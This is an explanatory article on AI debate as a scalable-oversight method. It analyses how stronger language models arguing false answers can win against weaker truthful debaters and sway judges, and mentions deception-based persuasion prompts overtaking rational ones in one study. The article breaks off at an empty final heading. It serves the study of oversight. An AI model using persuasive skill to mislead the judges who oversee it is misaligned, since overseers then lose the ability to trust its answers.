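# Who wins adversarial debates between language models of differing strength

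## How debates between language models are run and scored

AI debate is a procedure for getting reliable answers from language models that know more than the person questioning them. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a human or model judge reads the exchange and picks one. Researchers study debate mainly as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Most experiments use two equally strong debaters. Unequal debates are harder because a strong model may argue for the wrong answer against a weak model arguing for the right one, and the judge cannot look the answer up. The outcome depends on how much being right helps a debater compared with being good at arguing.

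### One debate from start to finish

Many later experiments follow a set-up used by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and concern science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the debaters, not the judge, can read the story. Each question keeps two of its four original answers, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators considered most tempting.

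The question in one of these debates is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie. In answer A, she joins him on a prospecting hike, and they find no radioactivity but enjoy their lunch. In answer B, he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Answer A is correct, so Debater A has the true side and Debater B the false side. Neither debater is told in its instructions which answer is correct.

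In round one, both debaters write at the same time. Debater A quotes lines about a morning's search and some sandwiches. Debater B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. In round two, each debater reads and attacks the other's opening. Debater A points out that the isotope lesson takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B offers another of Eddie's explanations and calls the hike an educational journey. In round three, Debater A repeats its point about the order of events, and Debater B now claims only that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story. The human judge reads the whole transcript and picks A with 85% confidence.

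Software compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match. This stops debaters from inventing quotations, but they can still quote a sentence out of context, as Debater B did with the isotope lesson. The true side won here because Debater A noticed where that conversation happened in the story. A weaker model might have missed it, leaving the judge with two plausible accounts and little basis for choosing between them.

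The format has changed little since. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also give each debater three simultaneous turns, capped at 100 words. They avoid alternating turns because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

Scoring requires two swaps. The two debaters argue each question twice and switch sides in between, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The second swap reverses the order of the answers on the page, because model judges often favour an answer for its position. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base always chose the answer labelled A, so they showed each transcript to the judge twice, with the positions reversed the second time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that randomising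 the order was enough, which halves the number of judgements needed.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. It compares the problem to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, the two copies can play to the end, and the novice then only has to count the score. Debate is supposed to narrow a large disagreement in a similar way, until what remains is small enough for the judge to settle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) gives the same motive, arguing that once AI systems match or exceed people across many tasks, it may take an equally capable system to point out flaws in their output.

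The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep the story consistent with whatever the opponent brings up, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated whether the conjecture holds as an empirical question, with an answer that could vary between settings.

The first test in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Both players saw the image, but the judge did not. One player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge, a small image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one of them to work. The result clearly supports the paper's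 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but in a very simple setting where neither player could lie about the evidence.

Irving and colleagues deliberately had both players in that test run the same search algorithm. They assumed that debaters would be roughly matched in strength, because a debater that is too strong may tell lies its opponent cannot refute. To keep debaters matched, they proposed self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself. The paper's mathematical results also assume optimal play. The original case for debate therefore offers little evidence about what happens between unequal debaters.

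Unlike most later experiments, the 2018 game also lets the debaters choose their answers, and even agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides so that one debater always defends a false answer and they can measure how often it wins. Kenton and colleagues also tried a compromise called open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the models more freedom by having one propose a solution and letting a critic decide whether to agree.

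### Win rate, judge accuracy and consultancy

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, normally averaged over both assignments of sides. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so it can be used as a training target. The false-side win rate counts only the debates in which the debater had the incorrect answer. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, so it requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy only for self-play debates, as does *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025).

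Researchers measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues credit this baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The consultant defends the wrong answer in half of the runs. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a worst-case imitation of training on feedback from people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and they concede that the even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues raise a similar objection and let their consultant argue for its own solution instead.

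Consultancy is also useful for studying unequal debaters because it approximates the extreme case, in which the weaker debater contributes nothing.

### Elo ratings, for each debater and for each side

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn a large set of win rates into a single scale. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first should win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

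Debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated debater's predicted win rate to 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so researchers fix one debater's rating at zero and search for the ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates.

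An Elo rating measures how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge. In one match run by Khan and colleagues, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism debated a plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude won 86.5% of the debates, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 320 points. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, Claude won 70.5%, a lead of about 150 points.

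A single rating also blends a debater's performance on the two sides, which is exactly the distinction that a mismatched debate turns on. Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues after them, therefore treat each debater as two players, one who only ever argues for correct answers and one who only ever argues for incorrect ones. The chance that debater 1 on the true side beats debater 2 on the false side is then

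p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2,false − E1,true)/400))

A model's truth advantage is the difference between its two ratings. If the difference is zero, each side is equally likely to win when the model debates itself, so the judge learns nothing from the debate.

### Stronger than whom?

Descriptions of debate experiments often call the debaters strong without specifying whether one debater is being compared with the other or both with the judge. The debater gap is the difference in strength between the two debaters. The judge gap is the difference in strength or information between the debaters and the judge. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argue about a story the judge has not read, the judge gap is large and there is no debater gap.

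Hiding the story from the judge is the simplest way to create a gap between judge and debaters, and it works even when the judge is a very capable model. The alternative is to show everything to a less capable judge. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before four judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with human non-experts and models from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.2 as judges, and relied on public benchmarks to establish who was stronger. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap directly, by the share of problems each model solves alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. In one of their coding pairings, the debater solves 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Experiments with a "weak judge" can therefore differ greatly, since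 the gap is 50 percentage points in the first pairing and 8.5 in the second.

The most obvious way to make debaters differ in strength is to use different base models. Best-of-N sampling produces debaters of different strengths from one model. The model writes N candidate arguments, a scoring model rates how persuasive each would be, and only the top one enters the debate. In the version by Khan and colleagues, the scoring model, like the judge, has not read the story, and it rates each candidate against a stock reply in which the opponent just insists that it is right. Reedi and colleagues keep the model unchanged and evolve its prompts. In each of 20 generations, prompts built around styles such as rationality, authority or emotional appeal compete in tournaments, the worse half is dropped, and a model writes variations on the rest.

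*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains debaters by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward and keeping the judge frozen throughout. If both debaters are copies of the model in training, they improve together, so the gap in strength between debaters and judge widens while the gap between the two debaters stays at zero.

Unequal access to information could also produce a debater gap, if only one debater had read the story. In the hidden-story experiments above, both debaters have access to it.

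### What self-play accuracy leaves out

Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy in self-play rises as debaters become more persuasive. A strong liar could still beat a weak truth-teller, as the Elo formula shows.

Suppose every debater has the same truth advantage of T points, so that its true-side rating lies T/2 above its overall rating and its false-side rating T/2 below. Let the strong model's overall rating exceed the weak model's by G. When the weak model argues for the truth against the strong one, its lead is

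(E_weak + T/2) − (E_strong − T/2) = T − G

The true side is the favourite only while T is larger than G. Self-play accuracy reveals T. It carries no information about G, since a model has no lead over itself. With T fixed at 100 points, the formula gives these values for judge accuracy:

| Debater gap G | Self-play, either model | Strong model on true side | Weak model on true side | Average of the two mismatched debates |
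|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% | 50% | 63% |
| 200 | 64% | 85% | 36% | 60% |
| 400 | 64% | 95% | 15% | 55% |

Self-play accuracy is the same in every row, while the strong model's win rate on the false side rises from 36% to 85%. Averaging over both assignments is the fair way to compare debaters, but here it reduces a large drop in accuracy on one side to the nine-point drop in the last column.

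If the two models have different truth advantages, T becomes the average of the two. A truth advantage that grows with skill could offset part of the gap, but whether that is enough depends on how fast it grows. How well ratings can predict the answer depends on the matches used to calculate them. Khan and colleagues paired debaters who were close in the rankings, an efficient way to sort all 20. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, one debater won more than three quarters of the debates in only four of the 40 matches, and the top-ranked debater never met the bottom-ranked one.

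## The view that skill helps the side arguing the truth

Optimists about debate hold that persuasive skill helps a debater more when it is arguing for the truth. A capable debater with the correct answer can find the evidence that settles the question, while a debater with the wrong answer has to work around that evidence, however capable it is. If this is right, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, and developers could train models to win debates without knowing the answers themselves. The first large test supported the prediction about judges' accuracy, but most of the evidence for it still comes from one reading-comprehension dataset and from debates between models of equal strength.

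### Student debaters and GPT-4 debaters

The first encouraging results came from human debaters. Kenton and colleagues recount that earlier human debates of one or two turns on QuALITY had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a New York University study, used longer debates and better debaters. Twelve of its 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team. Each debater could reveal up to 250 characters of the story per turn. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, which rewarded being convincing whether or not the answer was correct.

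Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the 154 human debates, compared with 74% when they heard only one human consultant. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate did not improve accuracy. Judges were correct 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a single GPT-4 consultant.

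GPT-4 was a weak debater. Its two copies together quoted 127 characters of new text per round, out of 500 allowed, while the human pairs quoted 362. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for humans. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5.

The researchers took this as a sign that debate works better with better debaters. They found further support in the human debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater had left out important evidence, a mistake that more skilled debaters should make less often.

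This is weak evidence of a trend. The gap between 78% and 84% is not statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides debating skill. The team also added the AI debaters in July 2023, five months after it began collecting debates, and the pool of participants changed during the study. A better test would compare many debaters of different strengths under the same rules.

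### A tournament of twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues ran that test with 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They left some debaters unmodified. They strengthened others with best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, or by having another model criticise each draft so that the debater could revise it. A few debaters used both methods.

Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, which took 40 matches over four rounds instead of the 190 needed to match every debater with every other. They started from a rough ranking and paired each debater with the nearest-ranked opponent it had not yet met. The winner of each match got a point, and they re-sorted the list before the next round. In each match, the debaters argued both sides of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The results gave every debater an overall Elo rating and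 a separate rating for each side.

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall tournament ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 questions that had not appeared in the tournament. Judge accuracy in these debates correlated strongly with the debaters' tournament ratings.

The overall rating can be calculated without an answer key, so a developer could use it to choose the most persuasive debaters and expect more accurate judgments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extends the claim to models trained to win.

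The accuracies themselves were high. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16 sampling, a GPT-4-Turbo judge that had not read the story picked the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it had only the question and the two answers. Given the whole story, the same judge reached 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the distance between a judge with no help and a judge with full information:

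(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.62

Human judges did even better, at 88% with debate and 60% without. The 88% comes from 21 judges answering 47 questions, and the 60% from a separate batch of 24.

The upward trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. It weakened when Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base, a different model from the judge, to choose among the candidate arguments. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on choosing arguments that suit the particular judge.

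The trend is less clear with human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on them, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 by the model judges and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60. The human judges were clearly less accurate with either one than with the best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141, which fits the optimistic view. But their accuracy was almost the same with both weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap between the two, so people and models evidently find different things persuasive.

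Optimisation also affected human judges' accuracy less than the choice of model did. Their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including an early one without best-of-N sampling. However, the questions changed between experiments.

Two small replications used the same dataset. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the published code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no optimisation for persuasiveness. The judge scored 40% without debate and 82.5% with it, close to the 85% it scored when it could read the story. This is good evidence that debate helps a judge who cannot see the text, but it provides little evidence about whether skill helps, because Fleming tested debaters of only one strength.

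Reedi and colleagues varied debater strength by evolving prompts for persuasiveness. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a prompt's rating and judge accuracy on unseen questions was 0.892. However, the run used only ten questions, and it included a family of prompts deliberately kept inept as a control, which would tend to raise the correlation. In another run, on 100 questions, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two. This raises the possibility that tactics favoring the truth win early and deceptive ones win later, which would count against the optimistic view, but two generations of one run are too few to tell.

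### Why better debaters might favour the truth

Stronger debaters' greater skill at finding evidence best explains the QuALITY results. Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in the self-play debates. Within each model family, stronger debaters quoted the story word for word more often, and their quotations tended to be longer. Weaker debaters more often repeated themselves or invented lines. The number of quotations alone did not decide the results, since GPT-4-Turbo outperformed the Claude models even though they quoted most often, in shorter pieces.

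Once their instructions were strict enough, the judges took account of whether a quotation was marked as verified. Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified in finished debates. This made no difference with an early version of the judge's prompt. With a stricter version, accuracy was high when the false side's quotations were relabelled and low when the true side's were. Judges were also more accurate when they saw quotations without any arguments.

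Both sides can quote accurately, as the debate about Eddie and the isotopes showed. But every annotator given unlimited time with the story answered this dataset's questions correctly. The complete text therefore always supports the true answer, and the side arguing for it gains most from a thorough search. A more skilled debater on the false side can also find better quotations, but only from passages that merely seem to support its answer.

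Human judges' mistakes suggest that the side arguing the truth could have argued much better. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the true side had chosen its quotations badly, and often the story contained a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, the true side had not responded adequately to its opponent. The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% as well, and in those debates more skill might not have helped.

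Results on debate length support the idea that a truthful debater has better evidence to show. They give much less support to the 2018 conjecture that lies are easy to refute, since refuting a lie takes at least one exchange. In the QuALITY debates, model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell noticeably with more. Kenton and colleagues point out that debaters may gain nothing on this dataset from attacking each other's answers, because the opening statements can already settle the question. In their own experiments, cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect.

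### When the judge can see everything the debaters see

Valentine, who co-wrote the tournament study, noted that the link between debater rating and judge accuracy had been tested only on QuALITY, and hoped that someone would try other datasets.

Kenton and colleagues tested debaters of differing strength on nine datasets. In three, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Five were closed tasks, in which everyone had the same information, covering exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text with images. They varied debater strength mainly by changing the model, from Gemma 7B through GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 to Gemini Pro 1.5. The fifth debater was Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. They calculated ratings from 512 debates, spread evenly over the datasets, in which both sides made only an opening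 statement. Their formula divides rating differences by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead corresponds to a slightly lower expected win rate than in the earlier tournament.

All five debaters had a truth advantage, meaning they did better when arguing for the correct answer. When judges could not see the text, they were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, and the truth advantage seemed to grow slightly with rating. On closed tasks, the advantage did not clearly grow, and the debaters were closer together in both rating and the judge accuracy they produced. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the debaters when they can work on the question themselves. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues called the overall result weakly positive.

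On closed tasks, it is unclear whether strong debaters help a weaker judge at all. With Gemini Pro 1.5 debating, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better than it answered alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate. Khan and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 2 did no better on exam questions when it judged GPT-4 debating them than it did with no debate.

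The judge's lack of practice may be part of the trouble. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, Charlie George trained GPT-3.5 to judge using 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, labeled with the correct answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, each reduced to the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For comparison, he trained a second copy of GPT-3.5 on the same questions and answers without the debates. On 1,000 new questions, the second copy scored 69.2%, while the judge scored 73.2% with ordinary GPT-4o debaters and 75.2% when the debaters used best-of-4 sampling. The corresponding scores for GPT-4o mini were 73.0%, 79.3% and 79.8%.

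Accuracy also rose with debater rating for the trained GPT-3.5 judge. A commenter on the post objected that this judge had trained only on GPT-4o debates, so its accuracy might fall for weaker debaters because of their unfamiliar style rather than their lack of skill. George replied that an untrained judge gave the debaters roughly the same ratings. That supports the ratings but leaves the accuracy trend open to the objection, because no debater raised the untrained judge's accuracy above the no-debate baseline. Training judges on debaters of mixed skill, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, did not work either, and George suspects that those judges learned to ignore the debates.

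Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, moved the test to mathematics and changed what it measures. They object to using judge accuracy as the yardstick. A judge who believed everything a model said would be quite accurate today, because current models usually tell the truth, but it would give the models no reason to keep doing so. Their alternative is the agent score difference, the extra reward that a model earns by arguing for the true answer instead of the false one:

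ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that it gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one.

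The experiment used 100 grade-school word problems, each with a plausible wrong solution written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The five debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. For the reported results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which cannot become infinite. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the score difference simplifies to 4p − 2, where p is the judge's probability for the correct answer. The four-turn version of these debates averaged 1.42, which means the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 86%. With no help, the average was 1.24, or about 81%. The gain is small, and the judge could solve most of the problems alone.

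The score difference was larger for more capable debaters in all four versions of debate tested. Capability was measured as the reward a model could expect across both sides, with more weight on the side that earned the higher reward. In self-play, this measure and the score difference come from the same verdicts, so some of the association may result from how they are calculated. The earlier tournament avoided this problem by rating debaters on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. The benchmark result comes from only five debaters and one judge, so it is only tentative evidence that the trend can appear outside reading comprehension.

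Carro and colleagues used a far more capable debater than any of these, Claude Opus 4.5, and hid no text from the judges. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the experiment was designed so that about half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so they were still wrong about two times in five even with two very capable debaters. The results for AI judges were mixed. Because only one model debated, the experiment cannot show whether a weaker debater would have done worse.

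### When only one debater improves

In every accuracy trend described here, both debaters became stronger together, so none of the trends shows how a weak model arguing the true side fares against a strong one arguing the false side. In 2023, the New York University team argued that honest debaters would make fewer mistakes as they improved, but added that they expected dishonest debaters to improve as well and that the outcome needed testing.

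The growing truth advantage looks like an answer, because it means that skill adds more to the true side than to the false side. The Elo formula shows how much more it would have to add. Suppose that a model's truth advantage increases by k points for every point of overall rating, and that the advantage is split evenly around that rating, as in the earlier calculation. If the weak model has a truth advantage of T, and the strong model's overall rating is G points higher, the strong model's truth advantage is T + kG. When the weak model argues for the truth, its lead over the strong one is

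T − (1 − k/2)G

When k is zero, this equals T − G, as with the fixed truth advantage. For any k below 2, the weaker model's lead on the true side still shrinks as the gap grows, and a large enough gap makes the stronger model the favourite even though it is arguing the false side. The weaker model keeps its lead at every gap only if k is at least 2. At k = 2, a model's false-side rating no longer rises with its skill, and all of its extra skill goes into arguing for the truth.

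With anything less, self-play accuracy can improve while the weaker truth-teller loses more often. The figures below use T = 100 and k = 0.5.

| Debater gap G | Judge accuracy when the stronger model debates itself | Win rate of the weaker model on the true side against the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 70% | 54% |
| 200 | 76% | 43% |
| 400 | 85% | 24% |

Khan and colleagues found that models become relatively better at arguing for correct answers, which requires only that k be greater than zero. Kenton and colleagues found no clear growth in the truth advantage with rating on the closed tasks they studied. On those tasks k may be close to zero, in which case almost nothing offsets the stronger debater's lead.

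## The view that the stronger debater wins whichever side it argues

On a pessimistic view of debate, truth helps a debater, but a large enough difference in skill outweighs that help, so that the judge usually accepts whichever answer the stronger model defends. The judge has only the debaters' arguments to go on, so having the correct answer helps a debater little if it overlooks the decisive evidence or cannot explain what is wrong with its opponent's case.

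Only debates between unequal models can test this view, and researchers have run few of them. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still had a model debate a copy of itself. The most detailed results come from Khan and colleagues' tournament, for which they published the outcome of all 40 matches under three different judges.

### Forty matches between unequal debaters

Khan and colleagues call one debater more persuasive than another if it wins more than half of their debates. The more persuasive debater therefore wins every match by definition, which is not evidence that stronger debaters win. A fair test needs a measure of strength that does not come from the match itself.

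The underlying model is one measure of a debater's strength. Before the tournament, the team ranked the debaters using smaller trial tournaments, placing every GPT-4-Turbo debater above every Claude 2.1 debater, followed by Claude 1.3 and then GPT-3.5-Turbo. Fifteen of the 40 matches paired different models, and with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the higher-ranked model won 14 of them. In the other, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo lost 45% to 55% to a Claude 2.1 that had both best-of-4 sampling and critiques.

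In 13 matches using best-of-N sampling, both debaters were the same model and differed mainly in how many candidate arguments they sampled. The debater with more candidates won 12. In the other match, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 by 50.5% to 49.5%, effectively a draw. Khan and colleagues suggest that the higher randomness setting they used for the 32 samples may have made the arguments too varied for the extra samples to help.

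Most of the margins were modest. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won 53% of its debates against the best-of-4 version. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained far more from sampling, and its best-of-16 version won 77.4% of its debates against the unmodified model. Claude 2.1 with critiques had the highest win rate, 86.5% against an unmodified GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### What an average over both sides implies

All these figures average a debater's results on the true and false sides, but the pessimistic view concerns only the false side. The tournament produced 80 win rates, one for each assignment of sides in each match, and the published results combine them into 40 averages. The separate rates do not seem to be public. The data folder in the team's code release, ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, contains debates from the human trial, not the tournament.

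The averages still limit what can have happened on each side. Let s be the stronger debater's average win rate, t its win rate on the true side and f its win rate on the false side. Then

s = (t + f) / 2, so f = 2s − t

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so t is at most 1 and

f ≥ 2s − 1

The judge is correct when the stronger debater wins on the true side or loses on the false side. Judge accuracy over the two assignments is therefore

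(t + 1 − f) / 2 = t + 0.5 − s ≤ 1.5 − s

The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published averages with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Khan and colleagues did not report these values.

| Match (winner first) | Average win rate | False-side win rate, at least | Judge accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 v. GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 | 50.5% | 1% | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo unmodified | 77.4% | 55% | 72.6% |
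| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 | 81.9% | 64% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-4 with critiques v. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-2 | 82.9% | 66% | 67.1% |
| Claude 2.1 with critiques v. GPT-3.5-Turbo unmodified | 86.5% | 73% | 63.5% |

For the near-even match, the limits are too loose to be useful. But a debater that averages more than 75% must win most of its debates on the false side, even if it wins every debate on the true side. In four matches, a debater averaged more than 75%. One of those averages, 77.4%, is too close to 75% to be sure, because the standard error on 582 debates (two for each of the 291 questions) is about 1.7 percentage points even if every debate is treated as independent. The other three are well above 75%.

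The actual false-side win rates are probably higher than these minimums, which assume that the stronger debater never lost when it had the correct answer. If having the correct answer never hurts a debater, its false-side win rate f cannot exceed its overall win rate s. Claude 2.1 therefore won between 73% and 86.5% of its false-side debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and judge accuracy in that match was between 50% and 63.5%.

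When the weaker debater argued for the truth, the judge could do worse than with no debate at all. When GPT-3.5-Turbo defended the correct answer against Claude 2.1, the judge picked that answer at most 27% of the time. On similar questions, the same judge was right 48% of the time without a debate. Averaged over both assignments of sides, the debates may have helped the judge a little, but only because the stronger model defended the correct answer half the time.

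### How large a gap cancels the truth advantage

The Elo formula gives a rough idea of where the balance tips. With truth advantage T and debater gap G, the stronger debater's win rate on the false side is

f = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − G)/400))

If T is 200, twice the value in the earlier examples, judge accuracy in self-play is 76%, about what GPT-4-Turbo achieved with best-of-16 sampling.

| Debater gap G | Stronger debater's average win rate | Its win rate on the false side |
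|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% |
| 100 | 60% | 36% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |
| 400 | 86% | 76% |

The middle column can be used to place real matches on the scale. Claude 2.1's average win rate of 86.5% against GPT-3.5-Turbo corresponds to a gap of about 400 points and a false-side win rate of about 76%. That false-side rate is within the range calculated from the published average.

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with best-of-16 sampling, had ratings 201 points apart. On these assumptions, GPT-4-Turbo arguing for a wrong answer would have roughly even odds against GPT-3.5-Turbo arguing for the right one.

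The truth advantage was smaller for lower-rated debaters, so a value taken from GPT-4-Turbo's self-play is probably too high when the opponent is GPT-3.5-Turbo. If T is 100, an average win rate of 86.5% would imply a win rate of about 80% when arguing the false side. The formula also wrongly treats all questions as equally hard to argue, so these figures are useful mainly for showing how quickly the odds shift.

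### The same transcripts before three judges

A more accurate judge is not necessarily less swayed by a stronger debater's skill. After the tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges in self-play debates, but it also gave the winners of the four most lopsided matches wider margins than the other two did.

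| Match (winner first) | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo unmodified | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-32 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-4 with critiques v. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-2 | 82.9% | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude 2.1 with critiques v. GPT-3.5-Turbo unmodified | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |

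GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts produced the widest margin in 28 of the 40 matches, probably because poorer judges often miss the difference between a good argument and a bad one, and their errors pull every result towards 50%. A more careful judge rewards the better argument more consistently, even when it supports a wrong answer.

In the match between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8, the stronger debater won between 64% and 82% of the debates in which it argued the false side when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and between 39% and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show that GPT-4-Turbo was fooled more often as a judge. A better judge could widen the average margin mostly by giving the stronger debater more of the debates in which it was right. Only the unpublished win rates for each side would show whether that happened.

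Part of the wider margin may also come from tuning to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo scored the candidate arguments and critiques throughout the tournament, so debaters that used them were presenting material this judge had already rated as convincing. The best-of-16 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo finished 27 points above an even split with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, but only 14 points above it with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. A preference for its own writing is a less likely explanation, because Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model, and GPT-4-Turbo gave its widest margin to a Claude debater.

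Work on model judges outside debate fits the idea that wide gaps are easier to judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare pairs of answers, then repeated each comparison with the order reversed. One set of answers came from six models of very different ability, and the other came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were inconsistent about three times as often when the answers were close in quality. This suggests that the results of near-even matches in the tournament are quite noisy, while those of lopsided matches reflect differences that judges notice reliably. Judges may still reliably prefer the wrong answer.

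### Were the losers just incompetent?

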